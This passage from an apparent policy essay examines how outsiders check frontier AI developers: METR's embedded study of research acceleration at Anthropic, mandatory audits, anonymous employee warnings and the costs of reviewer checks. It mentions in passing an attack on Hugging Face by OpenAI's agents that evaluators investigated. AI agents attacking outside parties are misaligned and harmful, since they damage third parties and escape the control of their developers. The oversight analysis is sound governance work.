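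The first substantial result came from a study of Anthropic that began before the September pledge. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

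Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Cotra did not work on, more cautiously found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

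Outsiders with access to much of the company's data therefore reached an answer less convenient for the company than the one it had published. Bias among its leaders could explain the difference, but so could a wish to reassure investors or an honest disagreement, since much of the evidence had several plausible readings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If so, the study corrected the public's understanding more than the company's.

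The public still can't check the work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish replied that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster, which is a real danger but also the reason a company guarding its lead would give.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings, so a leader like Ruth could read the whole report, agree with it and still launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings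 have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Audits required by law

A company that invites evaluators can stop inviting them, but a law Illinois passed in 2026 makes audits mandatory for developers of the most powerful models. The law is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, but a large experiment in India shows what can go wrong with mandatory audits and how to improve them.

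The state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire outside auditors, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers then changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

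This evidence is unusually relevant because the experimenters assigned the check at random and the harm fell on the neighbours. It suggests that who selects and pays the auditor matters at least as much as whether the law requires one. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, although METR and Transluce refuse payment from them. The danger of an AI model is also much harder to measure than smoke. Without an agreed way to measure that danger or a legal limit on it, even an honest auditor may have little to report.

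### Warnings without names

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees may be afraid to. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They could be afraid even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is right.

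Caviola and colleagues proposed anonymous warnings, which would reduce the fear of speaking up. A company could ask all its engineers each month how likely the next system is to do serious harm, and show the leader and the board all the answers without names. Engineers who privately share a worry would no longer have to wait for someone else to speak first.

Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. In 1975 the American aviation regulator invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could punish them. The next year NASA took over collecting the reports and began removing names before sharing them. It has since received more than a million reports. That shows people will report if they trust the recipient, but the total doesn't measure how many accidents the reports prevented. Anonymity would be harder to protect in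 a laboratory where only four people know about a test.

### What checks can cost

Every check will sometimes stop something that should have gone ahead. Take the same invented payoffs as before, 1 for success and −10 for catastrophe, and suppose a leader proposes ten launches. Nine carry a 2% risk and are worth 0.78 each on average. The tenth carries a 30% risk and is worth −2.3. A reviewer with an 80% chance of stopping the dangerous launch prevents an average loss of 1.84. If she also wrongly stops 20% of the good launches, she loses 1.40, so the check is still worth having. If she wrongly stops 30%, she loses 2.11, and the check does more harm than good. A reviewer who only delays the good launches loses much less, unless a more careless rival uses the time to get ahead.

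Reviewers can also become too friendly with the people they review. After the financial crisis, an internal study led by David Beim found that staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. AI evaluators have a further reason to defer, since they rely on developers to invite them back. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, stood by their findings. But Reuters reports that they admitted the fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future shaped their judgement calls when they drafted and edited the report.

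Reviewers also want status. An evaluator can become famous by exposing a scandal, and can impress her peers with access to models nobody else has seen. A trustee may enjoy being the person who protects humanity from disaster as much as any founder does. So moving a decision from a leader to a reviewer may only change whose vanity affects it. Using several reviewers helps, but the rule for combining their views matters. Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each wrongly objects to 10% of good projects and misses 20% of dangerous ones.

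| Rule | Good projects stopped | Dangerous projects let through |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can stop a project | 41% | 0.03% |
| Three of the five must object | 0.9% | 6% |

Under the first rule, the most fearful reviewer decides for everyone, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. This makes sense where a mistake could kill billions of people, but the second rule is better for ordinary products. Both sets of figures depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the same company chose all five and each hopes to be invited back.
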